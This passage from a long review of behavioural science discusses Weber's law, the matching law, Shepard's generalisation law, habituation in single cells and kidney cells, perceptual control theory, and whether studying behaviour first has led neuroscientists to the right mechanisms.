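Here I is the starting intensity, ΔI is the smallest noticeable change and k is a constant, in this case 1/40. Ernst Weber found this relation in the 1830s by asking people to compare weights. To notice a difference, they needed a larger fraction, about 1/30, when the weights rested on their hands than when they lifted them. So k depends on the sense and the task, and the law is only that k stays constant as the intensity changes.

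Researchers have since found the same proportionality in many animals and for more than simple sensations. When rats and pigeons judge how long something lasts, their errors grow in proportion to the duration. Monkeys, crows and fish find it easier to tell two numbers of objects apart when the ratio between them is larger. A similar pattern appears in the bacterium *E. coli*, which has no nervous system. Lazova and colleagues reported in 2011 that it responds in the same way to the same proportional change in a chemical attractant over a wide range of background concentrations.

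The law has known exceptions. In dim light, the smallest noticeable change grows with the square root of the intensity rather than in proportion to it. Photons arrive at random, so a count that averages 100 typically varies by about 10, and one that averages 10,000 by about 100, and no eye can detect a change smaller than this variation. With pure tones, the smallest noticeable change becomes a somewhat smaller fraction of the intensity as the sound gets louder, so listeners do better than the law predicts. The law also fails near the faintest stimulus an animal can detect.

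Many mechanisms could produce Weber's law. A brain might register intensity on a logarithmic scale, or its signals might become noisier as they grow. In 2019 Pardo-Vazquez and colleagues narrowed the choice by training rats to judge which ear was receiving the louder sound. When they raised the intensity of both sounds by the same proportion, the rats were no more accurate but decided faster, as if the same decision process were running at a higher speed. Most of the proposed mechanisms would not produce this pattern. A second behavioural regularity therefore helped to identify the mechanism behind the first, much as behaviour-first researchers recommend. It pointed to a mechanism in which neurons accumulate noisy evidence until it reaches a limit, but bacteria follow Weber's law through a different mechanism.

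### The matching law

The matching law describes how animals divide their responses between two sources of reward. If one source pays out 40 times an hour and the other 20 times, the animal should make two-thirds of its responses on the richer side:

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the animal's responses to each option, and R₁ and R₂ are the rewards it gets from them. *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response* (Herrnstein, 1961) describes the original experiment, in which three hungry pigeons could peck at a red key or a white one. A separate timer for each key made grain available after unpredictable intervals. Herrnstein kept the total at about 40 rewards an hour but changed how they were divided between the keys, from an equal split to a ratio of five to one and finally to all on one key. After weeks of sessions under each arrangement, each key's share of the pecks was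 within about 8% of its share of the rewards.

This close agreement depended on a rule that a bird could not get food for 1.5 seconds after changing keys. Without that delay, two of the birds made 50% and 56% of their pecks on a key that supplied about 66% of the rewards. Herrnstein thought that these birds switched too often because a peck just after a switch sometimes produced food. He also suspected that a longer delay might make the birds favour the richer key more than matching predicts. The law therefore seems partly to reflect the apparatus.

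Researchers now usually fit a more flexible version, the generalised matching law:

log(B₁/B₂) = a × log(R₁/R₂) + log b

The constant b measures bias towards one option for reasons other than reward, such as a preference for its colour. The constant a measures how sensitive the animal is to the ratio of rewards. When a is 1 and there is no bias, the equation is Herrnstein's original law. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* gives about 0.8 as a typical value of a for animals other than humans. With that value and no bias, an option that supplies four times as many rewards as the other gets 4 to the power 0.8, or about 3, times as many responses. That is about 75% of all responses, compared with 80% under strict matching.

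In this looser form the law covers a wide range of species. *Decision making in healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task* reports approximate matching in animals from fruit flies to people, and according to *The active time model of concurrent choice*, the generalised law also fits how wild pied wagtails divide their foraging. But there are substantial exceptions. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* found that mice and monkeys fell short of matching by widely varying amounts. *Large-N Rat Data Enables Phenotyping of Risky Decision-Making* found that the law described only a few of the rats in a gambling task, and some uninjured rats even preferred the worse options. In *Inferring reward prediction errors in patients with schizophrenia*, the healthy volunteers had a sensitivity of only 0.37, which means that with a four-to-one ratio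 of rewards, only 63% of choices would go to the better side. *Human free-operant performance varies with a concurrent task* notes that college students are often fairly insensitive to reward schedules.

A defender can explain away many of these failures by suggesting that the rewards differed in value in some way the experimenter did not measure, and that the animals were matching to value after all. That may be true in a particular case, but if "value" means whatever the animal's choices match, no result could contradict the law. A descendant of matching in *Explaining Performance on Interval and Ratio Schedules* carries a similar risk. In this version, an activity's share of the animal's time equals its share of "competitive weight", a product of terms such as the rate and the amount of food, each raised to its own power. This covers many more situations than Herrnstein's equation, but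 every extra power is another number to fit. It avoids Hull's problem only if researchers estimate those numbers in one experiment and use them unchanged to predict the results of the next.

### Shepard's law of generalisation

A pigeon that has learned to peck at a green light will also peck at a yellowish-green one, though less often. In 1987 Roger Shepard proposed a universal law for how quickly this generalisation falls off:

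g = e^(−kd)

Here g is the strength of generalisation between two stimuli, d is the distance between them and k sets how steeply g declines with distance. If g halves over one unit of distance, it falls to a quarter of its starting value over two units and an eighth over three.

Shepard inferred the distance between stimuli from generalisation rather than from physical measurements. Pigeons do not treat equal steps in wavelength as equal, so plotting their pecks against wavelength gives curves of different shapes for different colours. Shepard took a table of how much an animal or person generalised between every pair in a set of stimuli, and a computer arranged the stimuli as points in a space so that more easily confused pairs lay closer together. He assumed only that generalisation falls with distance, without specifying the shape of the curve. In about a dozen data sets from people and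 pigeons, including colours, shapes and speech sounds, the curves came out close to exponential.

Shepard also explained why this should happen. Berries that would make a bird ill occupy some region of the space of possible colours and sizes. A bird that has become ill from one berry knows that the region includes that berry, but not how large the region is. Almost every region that could contain the first berry would also contain a very similar one, but only the large regions would contain a very different one. When Shepard averaged over the possible sizes of the region, the chance that a second berry was also harmful fell roughly exponentially as it differed more from the first, under a wide range of assumptions about those sizes. He expected the law to hold wherever intelligent life had evolved, because the problem would be the same.

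Later researchers derived the same curve in other ways. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended Shepard's argument in 2001 to learners who have seen several examples. In 2018 Chris Sims derived the exponential from efficient coding, on the assumption that a perceptual system avoids harmful confusions as far as its limited capacity allows. Steven Frank argued in the same year that these explanations assumed more than they needed to. He showed that the exponential form follows if the pattern of generalisation does not depend on where we place the zero of the perceptual scale. If he is right, the law has more to do with what counts as a reasonable scale than with minds.

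Some evidence also counts against the law itself. When people have to tell apart very similar stimuli, generalisation often follows a bell-shaped curve, which is flat at the top where the exponential has a sharp peak. Shepard attributed this to perceptual noise, but others have treated it as a real exception. A deeper problem is that judgements of similarity sometimes depend on the direction of comparison, whereas distance does not. Amos Tversky reported in 1977 that people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China was to North Korea. No arrangement of points can reproduce that asymmetry without some further assumption.

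### Habituation

Habituation is a decline in response to a repeated stimulus, as when someone stops noticing a ticking clock. The typical curve is roughly exponential:

R(n) = R∞ + (R₀ − R∞) × e^(−n/τ)

R₀ is the response to the first stimulus, R∞ is the level at which the response settles, n is the number of repetitions, and τ sets how many repetitions the decline takes. But a response can also fade because of tiredness or a worn-out sense organ, so researchers rely on a list of behavioural hallmarks as well as the curve. Richard Thompson and Alden Spencer listed nine in 1966, largely from work on a leg reflex in cats whose spinal cords had been cut. Catharine Rankin and colleagues revised the list in 2009 and added a tenth. Three of the hallmarks are that the response recovers after a rest, a second round of habituation goes faster than the first, and weaker stimuli lead to faster habituation.

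*Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells* uses recovery to distinguish habituation from fatigue, but a tired muscle also recovers with rest. Dishabituation is a better test, as *Mechanisms of plasticity in a Caenorhabditis elegans mechanosensory circuit* explains. A new or unpleasant stimulus can immediately restore a habituated response, which it could not do if the animal were exhausted. The worm *C. elegans* habituates to taps on the side of its dish, and researchers hope its small nervous system will let them find the mechanism. Despite studying habituation in many species, they still understood very little about how it works.

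Habituation therefore differs from the other three candidates. It has no single precise equation, but it can still be tested through several separate predictions. A researcher who sees a response fade can check whether it also recovers, returns after a surprise, and fades faster the second time.

### Learning in cells without neurons

The hardest test for any of these principles is an organism with no nervous system. *Stentor coeruleus* is a single-celled, trumpet-shaped pond organism about a millimetre long. It anchors itself to a surface and feeds by drawing in particles. If something jolts it, it contracts into a ball within milliseconds and takes about a minute to stretch out again. When the jolts continue, it gradually stops contracting, but it will still contract at a stronger jolt, so it is not simply worn out.

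*Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (Rajan, Makushok and colleagues, 2023) tracked individual cells. Across a whole dish, the fraction of cells that contracted fell smoothly with repeated taps. But most single cells seemed to switch once, from contracting often to contracting rarely, and they switched at different times. Switches like these can add up to a smooth curve. For example, if each responsive cell had a 10% chance of switching after every tap, 90% of cells would remain responsive after one tap, 35% after ten and 12% after twenty. The fraction would decline exponentially even though no cell changed gradually. Of the 22 cells in the main experiment, 20 showed a significant step. The team could not strictly rule out gradual change from the steps alone, but the times at which the cells switched fitted the single-step account much better.

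A larger study, *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, tapped cells 60 times, let them rest for one to five hours, and tapped them 60 times again. It covered 1,200 cells and three intervals between taps. The team compared how fast cells learned in each round at moments when they were equally likely to contract, and found that the rates differed. The faster relearning in the second round therefore could not be explained just by cells starting it partly habituated because they had not fully recovered. The team concluded that the cells keep at least two memories, which fade at different speeds.

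The acellular slime mould *Physarum*, a giant single cell with many nuclei, provides evidence on another hallmark. *Thoughts from the forest floor* describes slime moulds that had to cross a bridge containing bitter quinine to reach food. They avoided the quinine less and less over five days, and others did the same with caffeine. *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* (Nishi, Tero and colleagues, August 2026) models habituation in the same organism.

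| Hallmark of habituation in animals | Result in an organism without neurons |
|---|---|
| The response recovers after a rest | After an hour's rest from taps one minute apart, *Stentor* cells had about 70% of their original response |
| A second round goes faster | Under the same conditions, they needed 36% fewer taps for the response to fall by half |
| Weaker stimuli cause faster habituation | *Stentor* stops contracting sooner when the taps are weaker |
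| More frequent stimuli cause faster habituation | True of *Stentor* by the clock, but the number of taps needed hardly changes |
| Habituation is specific to the stimulus | Slime moulds used to quinine still avoid caffeine, and the reverse |

This is good evidence that habituation does not need a nervous system, even when the definition requires more than a fading response. It is much less clear how different the underlying mechanism is from that in animals. In *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026) gave the cells drugs that stop them from making new proteins. Such drugs impair learning in animals, but *Stentor* learned faster and remembered for longer, which suggests that it needs new proteins to forget. The memory could also survive cell division. However, calcium seems to be important in both *Stentor* and animals.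 Adding calcium to the water improved the cells' learning, and a drug that blocks CaMKII, an enzyme involved in learning in animals, made it worse.

UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) describes this as machinery like that in human neurons, and Wallace Marshall, who led the research, suggests that brain cells may have inherited it from earlier cells that could learn on their own. That is plausible, but the drug also blocks certain calcium channels, so the experiment does not show that the enzyme is responsible. If Marshall is right, *Stentor* is a less independent test than it appears, because the cell and the animal would behave alike partly through inheriting some of the same parts.

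Whether single cells can also learn that one event predicts another has been in dispute for longer. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, revived the work of Beatrice Gelber, who claimed in the mid-twentieth century to have trained the single-celled *Paramecium*. Quanta Magazine's *What Can a Cell Remember?* (2025) explains that Gelber taught the cells to associate a bare wire with food. Other experiments with related organisms have given mixed results, according to Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?*

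Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* reports that Gershman's group has since tested *Stentor*. The group followed a weak tap with a strong one a second later, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. The cells contracted more at the weak tap over roughly the first ten pairs, then less as the trials continued. This rise may have occurred because the cells learned that a strong tap follows the weak one. But strong taps might also make a cell more responsive to any tap, so the important comparison is with cells that receive the same taps unpaired.

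### Spaced training in kidney cells

The spacing effect, another regularity of memory, appears in human cells from outside the nervous system. People remember more when they spread their study over several sessions than when they do it all at once. Hermann Ebbinghaus described this effect in 1885, after years of memorising nonsense syllables, and *Molecular Determinants of the Spacing Effect* reports it in species from invertebrates to primates. *Very Similar Spacing-Effect Patterns in Very Different Learning/Practice Domains* lists vocabulary, arithmetic rules and motor skills among the many kinds of material to which it applies.

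In 2024 Nikolay Kukushkin, Thomas Carew and colleagues tested kidney cells and cells from a neuroblastoma, a cancer of immature nerve cells. They gave the cells pulses of chemicals that activate the same internal processes as learning does in neurons. The cells carried an added gene that made them glow when a "memory gene" switched on. *Humans, sea slugs, kidney cells*, an account by the team, explains that the effect of one three-minute pulse faded within a couple of hours, while the effect of four such pulses, ten minutes apart, lasted for at least a day. A single pulse as long as the four combined switched the gene on less strongly, so the kidney cells responded to the timing of the stimulation as well as the amount.

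This shows that a spacing effect does not require a network of neurons, or even one neuron. But it is weaker evidence for a principle of behaviour than it might seem, because the researchers measured the activity of a gene in a dish, which most definitions of behaviour would not include. Kukushkin's reply is that scientists came to define memory by behaviour only because behaviour was easy to measure. If someone removes the neurons from a sea slug that has learned to flinch, he argues in Quanta Magazine, the memory is not lost just because the neurons no longer have a body to move. That seems right about memory, but it makes the spacing effect a principle about cells, only some of which control behaviour.

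The team also chose the chemicals and the gene because neurons use them in learning. The glowing protein was a reporter for CRE, a stretch of DNA where the protein CREB binds. Bickle takes CREB to explain memory in flies, sea slugs and mice. A reductionist could therefore say that the kidney cells behave like neurons because they contain the same molecular pathway. The result counts against explaining the spacing effect by circuits, but it fits a molecular explanation very well.

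### What would explain the same curve in different systems?

Some similarities between curves are weak evidence of a shared principle. Almost anything that starts high and settles at a lower level will look roughly exponential, and the *Stentor* experiments show that averaging can create a smooth decline which few individuals follow. A spacing effect could also arise from simple fatigue, since any process that tires during a long stimulus and recovers during a pause will respond more to several short pulses than to a single long one. To rule out such coincidences, researchers can look at individuals and check for a match in more than one feature. *Parallels between spacing effects during behavioral and cellular learning* (Kornmeier and Sosic-Vasic, 2012) points out that learning improves as the gap between sessions grows, then gets worse when the gap grows further, and that strengthening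 at synapses shows a similar pattern. A shared pattern with a best gap is less likely to be a coincidence than a shared advantage for spacing alone.

The systems may instead face the same problem. *Habituation as optimal filtering* makes this case for habituation. A *Stentor* that has contracted cannot feed, and a *Mimosa* plant that folds its leaflets when touched gets less light. Both do better if they respond to threats but ignore rain or rough water, and neither can immediately tell the difference. In Quanta Magazine, Samuel Gershman offers a similar explanation of the spacing effect. Events that recur over a long period suggest a stable world, where things are worth remembering, while a single burst may be a fluke.

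In *Matching provides efficient decisions*, Kubanek (2024) simulated 9,000 situations with two to ten options. An animal that used matching, trying each option once and then dividing its effort in proportion to the reward it got from each, would have earned about 90% of the maximum reward. An animal that searched for the best division would have needed at least 16 evaluations on average to do as well. The simulations show that matching would often be a good strategy, so evolution could have favoured it for that reason, but they don't show that this happened.

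If a shared problem explains the behaviour, changing the problem should change the behaviour, at least after enough learning or evolution. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff* notes that animals consistently match in tasks like Herrnstein's, where a reward waits until the animal collects it. In such tasks it makes sense to check the poorer option now and then, and matching is close to the best an animal can do. Tasks in which matching reduces the animal's reward are more revealing. William Vaughan set one up in 1981, and his pigeons moved towards matching even though it meant they got less food. They seemed to be using a simple rule, such as shifting towards whichever key was currently yielding more food per unit of time, and were evidently not calculating the best division for the task. Such a rule works well in most places where pigeons look for food.

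So a shared problem and a shared principle are compatible. A shared problem can explain why many organisms came to follow the same rule, and Vaughan's birds show that organisms may keep following it where it no longer helps. The evidence for a principle in the stronger sense is that a rule found in one set of conditions correctly predicts behaviour in new ones. Weber's law does this well over the middle range of intensities, but strict matching does it only for certain reinforcement schedules. Some researchers think the general principle is that animals control what they perceive, and that it is a mistake to look for it in such curves.

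Shared ancestry is the hardest explanation to exclude for similar behaviour across species, because all living cells are related. Researchers could get round this by building a system from different parts. *Engineering Basal Cognition* describes minimal gene circuits for habituation and for the advantage of spaced training. If a circuit designed only to show a fading response also learned faster the second time, that would be better evidence for a general principle than the same result in another cell that relies on calcium.

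## Is behaviour an animal's control of what it perceives?

Gomez-Marin proposes "Behavior is control" as a general principle. By this he means that an animal acts to keep certain quantities it senses, called controlled variables, near the values it prefers. Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, gives the example of holding an umbrella upright in the wind. The arm pushes one way and then the other, while the umbrella hardly moves. Someone who recorded only the arm would find its movements irregular, because the regularity lies in the angle of the umbrella as the person holding it sees and feels it.

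Wind tilts an umbrella, the tilt changes what the holder's arm does, and the arm changes the tilt, all at the same time. Gomez-Marin calls this circular causality and wants it to replace the input-to-output view of behaviour.

### From Dewey to Powers

The philosopher John Dewey made a similar complaint in 1896. In the usual account of a reflex, a child sees a candle and reaches for it, then feels a burn and pulls back. Dewey replied that the child begins by looking, which is already an act, and that looking guides the hand while the hand changes what there is to see. He therefore described the response as being "into" the stimulus as well as to it.

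In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow argued that purposeful behaviour depends on negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the difference between its present state and a goal. Wiener later named the study of such systems cybernetics. Scientists had distrusted purposes partly because a goal lies in the future and so cannot cause anything now. Feedback removes that difficulty. As Yin explains, a thermostat set to 25°C will warm a room that is at 10°C, and both the setting and the reading exist in the present.

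William Powers, who had trained in physics, developed this idea into perceptual control theory in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. An organism senses a quantity, compares it with an internal reference value, and acts according to the difference. Powers thought that cybernetics had misled biologists about where these steps take place. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) points out that the arrow marked "input" in Wiener's diagram stands for the goal, which the user of a machine sets from outside. In an animal the goal comes from within, but biologists took the arrow for a sensory stimulus.

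Yin finds the same mistake in a textbook account of flies. A fly inside a rotating striped drum turns with the drum, but slightly more slowly, so the stripes keep slipping past its eyes. The textbook called this slip the error, as if something outside the fly had already compared the two speeds. Yin says the slip is what the fly sees, and that the fly's brain compares it with the amount of slip the fly will tolerate.

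Powers also arranged control systems in a hierarchy, in which a higher system acts by changing the reference value of a lower one. A person's hand normally withdraws from heat, but someone carrying a hot cup can tolerate more heat than usual to avoid dropping it. The higher system does this by raising the amount of heat the lower system allows, not by controlling the muscles directly.

### The arithmetic of a loop

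Two equations describe the simplest loop:

p = a + d

a = G × (r − p)

The first describes the environment. The perceived quantity p is the sum of the animal's action a and a disturbance d, such as the wind. The second describes the animal, which acts in proportion to the gap between its target r and what it perceives. G is the loop gain, which here measures how strongly the animal responds to a given gap. Solving the two together gives:

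p = (G × r + d) / (1 + G)

If the target is 0, the disturbance 10 and the gain 99, the perceived quantity settles at 10/100, or 0.1. The action is 99 × (0 − 0.1), or −9.9. The animal cancels 99% of the disturbance without measuring it, since it senses only the 0.1 that remains. The table shows what happens when one thing changes and the disturbance stays at 10.

| Change | Perceived quantity | Action |
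|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | −9.9 |
| The animal responds twice as strongly to a gap | 0.05 | −9.95 |
| Each unit of action has half its usual effect | 0.2 | −19.6 |
| The target rises to 5 | 5.05 | −4.95 |

Doubling the animal's responsiveness changes its action by only half a percent, while halving the effect of its actions nearly doubles them. Plotting action against disturbance therefore mostly reveals how the two affect the controlled variable, which is a fact about the environment. Yin calls this a stimulus-response illusion. The activity of the arm muscles closely follows the wind, but no part of the brain converts wind into muscle contraction.

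By the same arithmetic, silencing a circuit can mislead a researcher about what it does. If silencing some neurons halved the gain, the error in what the animal perceives would double, but the action would change only from −9.9 to −9.8. A researcher who measured only the action might conclude that the neurons did nothing.

But this argument depends on good control. With a gain of 1, the action is −5, and doubling the gain changes it to about −6.7, so the animal's own properties are easy to see. Even when control is good, the delay before an animal responds can reveal something about its nervous system.

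An experiment Richard Marken published in 1980 shows how misleading the usual analysis can be. People moved a handle to keep a cursor on a target while a disturbance pushed the cursor around. The disturbance was the same on two separate runs, and people's handle movements on those runs were almost perfectly correlated. If the cursor's movements were the stimulus, they should also have been similar on both runs, but their correlation was low.

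The equations predict this pattern. Suppose the disturbance drifts with a standard deviation of 10, and people misjudge the cursor's position by a slowly changing amount with a standard deviation of 1. With a gain of 99, the handle movements on the two runs should correlate at 0.99 and the cursor movements at 0.01. People cancel nearly all of the disturbance, so most of the cursor's remaining movement comes from their own misjudgements, which differ between runs. In the model, people respond only to the cursor's position as they judge it, but the experimenter cannot see their misjudgements.

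### Testing for a controlled variable

If what an animal does is a poor guide to what it is controlling, researchers need another way to find out. Powers proposed the test for the controlled variable, which Gomez-Marin wants neuroscientists to add to experiments that switch circuits on and off. It has roughly these steps:

1. Guess a quantity that the animal might be keeping steady.
2. Work out how much a disturbance would change that quantity if the animal did nothing.
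3. Apply the disturbance, gently enough for the animal to respond, and measure the change. If it is as large as predicted, give up the guess.
4. If the change is much smaller, check that the animal's own actions are opposing the disturbance. A heavy table also resists a push.
5. Stop the animal from sensing the quantity, and check that control fails.
6. Repeat the test with similar quantities, to find the one that the animal protects best.

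Yin illustrates the logic with a man carrying a sofa from a truck to his living room. The work tires him, so an observer might wonder whether he wants to be tired. If someone offers to carry the sofa and he gladly accepts, he does not. If someone pushes the sofa back towards the truck, he will probably resist.

Catching a ball is a more serious example. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman considered a fielder standing where a ball will land. As the ball approaches on a simple arc, the tangent of the fielder's upward viewing angle rises at a steady rate. If the rise speeds up, the ball will land behind the fielder, and if it slows down, the ball will land in front. Fielders could therefore reach the right place by running in a way that keeps the rate steady, without working out where the ball will land.

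On an ordinary catch, this theory and its rivals predict similar paths. In 2009 Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren tested the theories against each other by using virtual reality to change the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. The fielders ran as if to keep the rate steady. Their paths did not fit the theory that fielders predict the landing point, or the theory that they keep the ball's apparent path straight. This is good evidence for a particular controlled variable, because the experimenters disturbed it in a way that made the theories' predictions differ.

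Yin's own experiment on rats is less decisive. Six hungry rats pressed a lever for food pellets, and the average number of presses needed for a pellet rose from 5 to 10 and then to 20. The rats pressed faster and kept receiving pellets at a fairly constant rate. Yin concludes that they were controlling this rate, and says that models based on reinforcement predict less pressing when each press brings less food. But an economist would say that the rats had inelastic demand for food, meaning that they obtained about the same amount even when it took more work. Giving the rats some free pellets would be a useful further test. If they are controlling the rate, they should reduce their pressing by about enough to offset the free pellets.

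### How much behaviour fits the loop?

Critics can object that a supporter of the theory can always choose the controlled variable after seeing the behaviour. If a fielder lets a ball drop, the supporter can say the fielder was controlling tiredness, or the risk of a collision. The test answers this objection for any one variable if researchers name the variable before they disturb it. It does not support the claim that all behaviour is control, since someone can always suggest another variable when the first one fails. Powers warned in 1978 against assuming that every example of behaviour involves control, a caution missing from Gomez-Marin's three words.

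Some movements are also too fast for feedback to guide them. A cuttlefish catches prey by shooting out its tentacles, and if an experimenter pulls the prey away just after the strike begins, the tentacles miss. Yin replies that such an abrupt change may only overwhelm a control system. A pigeon in a hurricane may move much like a rock of the same mass, even though pigeons can control their flight. That is true, but if researchers can blame every failure on an overwhelmed control system, no experiment could reveal a movement without feedback. To test the claim, they would have to say beforehand how fast the animal can correct itself. The cuttlefish may well correct its aim from one strike to the next without being able to correct it during a strike.

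A movement planned in advance can also look like control. A frog whose brain has been disconnected from its spinal cord will still use a hindlimb to wipe an irritant off its forelimb. If experimenters move the forelimb to a new position, the hindlimb still reaches the irritant. This shows that the frog can reach the same end by different movements, and Yin takes it as a sign of control. But the spinal cord might sense where the forelimb is and plan the whole wipe before it starts. To tell the difference, experimenters would have to disturb the hindlimb during the wipe.

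Delays are a problem even for slower movements. Suppose the animal in the worked example perceived 10 and responded to it in full before noticing any effect. Its action would be −990, the perceived quantity would become −980, and the next correction would be even larger. A loop with high gain therefore has to build up its action gradually, which takes time. This is why many neuroscientists who study movement think the brain also predicts the results of its commands.

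Yin rejects prediction as a general solution because, to calculate the right commands, a brain would need to know the masses of the limbs and the properties of the muscles, among other things. He compares relying on prediction to regulating a room's temperature with a thermostat that responds to the colour of the leaves outside. But a theory can combine prediction and feedback. In the theory that Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan published in 2002, the brain predicts the state of the body, updates the prediction from the senses, and corrects mainly those errors that would interfere with the task. So perceptual control theorists cannot claim to have discovered feedback. They add the claim that animals control perceptions rather than movements, and a test for identifying which perceptions an animal controls.

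Researchers who start from behaviour also disagree about this. Yin cites a 2010 review by Reza Shadmehr, Maurice Smith and John Krakauer as an example of the predictive approach. So Krakauer and Gomez-Marin can agree to study behaviour first and still favour different accounts of how an animal controls a movement.

Learning is the weakest part of the theory. Lindsay's 1974 review in *Science*, *Behaving Man*, praised Powers for seeing that animals reach the same goal by varied means. Lindsay noted that behaviourists who recorded lever presses had been recording achieved goals all along. But Powers explained learning as random changes in the nervous system, which continue until quantities such as hunger and pain return to safe limits. Lindsay thought this explanation empty, because there are so many ways to arrange 10¹¹ neurons and so few of them would work. Lindsay also found the higher levels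 of Powers's hierarchy speculative, since they included the control of principles such as honesty, and wanted to see a walking robot built to the design.

Yin still relied on random reorganisation nearly forty years later, but added more specific proposals about how animals learn to anticipate. An animal that hears a tone before each puff of air to its eye will learn to blink at the tone. Yin suggested that a higher system detects the tone and changes the reference value of the blink system. Blocking the red nucleus, a structure in the midbrain, stops the learned blink but not the blink to the puff. This shows that the learned blink depends on an extra pathway, which many other theories of learning would also predict.

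Brembs, in *The brain as a dynamically active organ*, argues that it matters whether we call a movement an action or a response, even if behaviour is a loop with no first step, because the choice affects which experiments people do. Researchers usually open the loop to simplify it, but tasks that otherwise look equivalent can give very different biological results with and without feedback. Brembs agrees that animals act to control what they sense, but puts more weight on activity that the brain generates without any stimulus. Cats, for example, can produce a walking rhythm after surgeons cut the sensory nerves to the spinal cord.

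### Bodies and histories

Two years after Gomez-Marin's essay offered control as the only principle, he and Ghazanfar proposed three in *The Life of Behavior* (2019): materiality, agency and historicity. Agency is closest to control, since it concerns loops of purpose and meaning. Materiality means that a brain works inside the body of a particular species, which is situated in a world. Historicity means that evolution and development produce individuals with their own pasts, so researchers cannot treat them as identical machines.

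Research on marmosets shows that changes in behaviour can come from the body as well as the brain. As these small monkeys grow, their cries give way to adult calls. Yisi Zhang and Asif Ghazanfar had infants breathe a mixture of helium and oxygen, which is easier to move in and out of the lungs and so imitates the effect of having a smaller body. The older infants' calls became more like those of younger ones. In a commentary on the work, Mindlin attributes the changes in the calls to the interaction between the nervous system and the mechanics of breathing. According to the University of Southern Denmark, the larynx changes too. An infant's vocal folds vibrate at low pitch, but at high pitch thin membranes on top of them vibrate instead, which makes loud, high calls simpler for the brain to control.

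History can matter just as much. The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* describes an animal that learns to approach when it hears a tone that signals a reward. If the tone later signals punishment, the animal learns to avoid it, although the sound has not changed. History also makes averages risky. If half of a group of animals prefer 20°C and the other half prefer 30°C, the group's average is 25°C, which none of them is trying to maintain.

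These principles limit how far a principle of behaviour can be independent of its substrate. The equations of the loop apply equally to a thermostat, a cell and a monkey, but they do not specify what the organism controls, what its target is or which actions will work. Those depend on its body and its past. Even having a target of its own depends partly on history. In The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Peter Tse points out that someone else sets a thermostat's target, whereas natural selection has shaped the targets of animals.

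Materiality is a general principle that may hold for every species. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a “Swimming Neuron”* applies all three principles to a single cell, which swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface. But anyone who uses materiality to explain a particular behaviour has to describe the parts that produce it, such as a marmoset's lungs or a *Paramecium*'s hairs. This is awkward for behaviour-first researchers who hope to explain behaviour without mentioning what the animal is made of. It is also awkward for anyone who looks for the mechanism only in the brain, since changing only the gas in an infant marmoset's lungs can change its calls.

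## Has studying behaviour first led researchers to the right mechanisms?

Krakauer and colleagues think that studying behaviour first is usually the best way to find mechanisms. They could be right even if an animal's body and past limit what a general principle can explain. We can test their claim against the history of neuroscience. A behavioural study supports it only if the study came first and gave researchers an idea they needed to find the mechanism, and if that mechanism turned out to be right.

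### How owls and gerbils locate a sound

A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In people the gap is at most about 700 microseconds (millionths of a second), and experimenters knew by the early twentieth century that people use it to judge direction.

In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed how the brain could measure the difference between a sound's arrival times at the two ears. In his model, each neuron in a row fires most when signals from both ears reach it together. Fibres from the left ear enter the row at one end and fibres from the right ear at the other, so the delay from each ear varies along the row. If a sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds before the right, the signals coincide at the neuron that the left ear's signal takes 100 microseconds longer to reach. The position of the most active neuron therefore indicates the sound's direction.

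Forty years later, Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found this arrangement in the barn owl. Fibres from the two ears enter a structure in the owl's brainstem from opposite sides, and the further a signal travels across it, the later it arrives. Krakauer and colleagues find it hard to imagine that anatomists and physiologists would have reached such a full explanation without Jeffress's scheme. That seems right, but Jeffress based the scheme on both behaviour and what physiologists had learned about how slowly signals travel along nerve fibres.

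Many researchers expected mammals to use the same method. In 2002 Antje Brand and colleagues found neurons in gerbils that responded best to gaps longer than a gerbil's small head can produce. These neurons receive precisely timed inhibition, and when the team blocked it with a drug, they responded best to gaps closer to zero. A gerbil may therefore judge a sound's direction from how strongly neurons on each side of the brain respond, rather than from which neuron responds most.

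A good analysis of the problem isn't always enough to identify the mechanism an animal uses. Owls and gerbils face the same problem in locating sounds, but Jeffress's solution fits owls much better than gerbils, and researchers had to record from neurons to discover this.

### Slowness in Parkinson's disease

People with Parkinson's disease move slowly, but they may still be able to move fast. In 2007 Mazzoni, Hristova and Krakauer asked seven patients and seven healthy people to reach for targets at various distances until they had made 20 movements within a required range of speeds. The patients were as accurate as the healthy people at the same speeds, so they did not seem to be slowing down to avoid mistakes. But they needed more attempts to reach 20, especially when the movement took more energy. The researchers concluded that patients are implicitly less willing to use energy to move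 fast.

Krakauer and colleagues say that this work led to Panigrahi and colleagues' mouse experiments on vigour. When those mice lost dopamine, they moved less vigorously, and the signal weakened in the cells that track vigour. A drug that the body converts into dopamine improved both.

The energy explanation has met serious objections. Herz and Brown (2023), in *Moving, fast and slow*, point out that very slow movements use more energy than movements at normal speed, because the body keeps using energy for as long as the movement lasts. Patients are also slow to relax their grip, which wastes energy. And if a patient's speed varies randomly around a low average, repeated attempts will eventually produce 20 fast movements, regardless of how the patient feels about effort. Herz and Brown suggest that patients have trouble switching between holding a position and moving, which would explain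 why they are slow to stop as well as to start.

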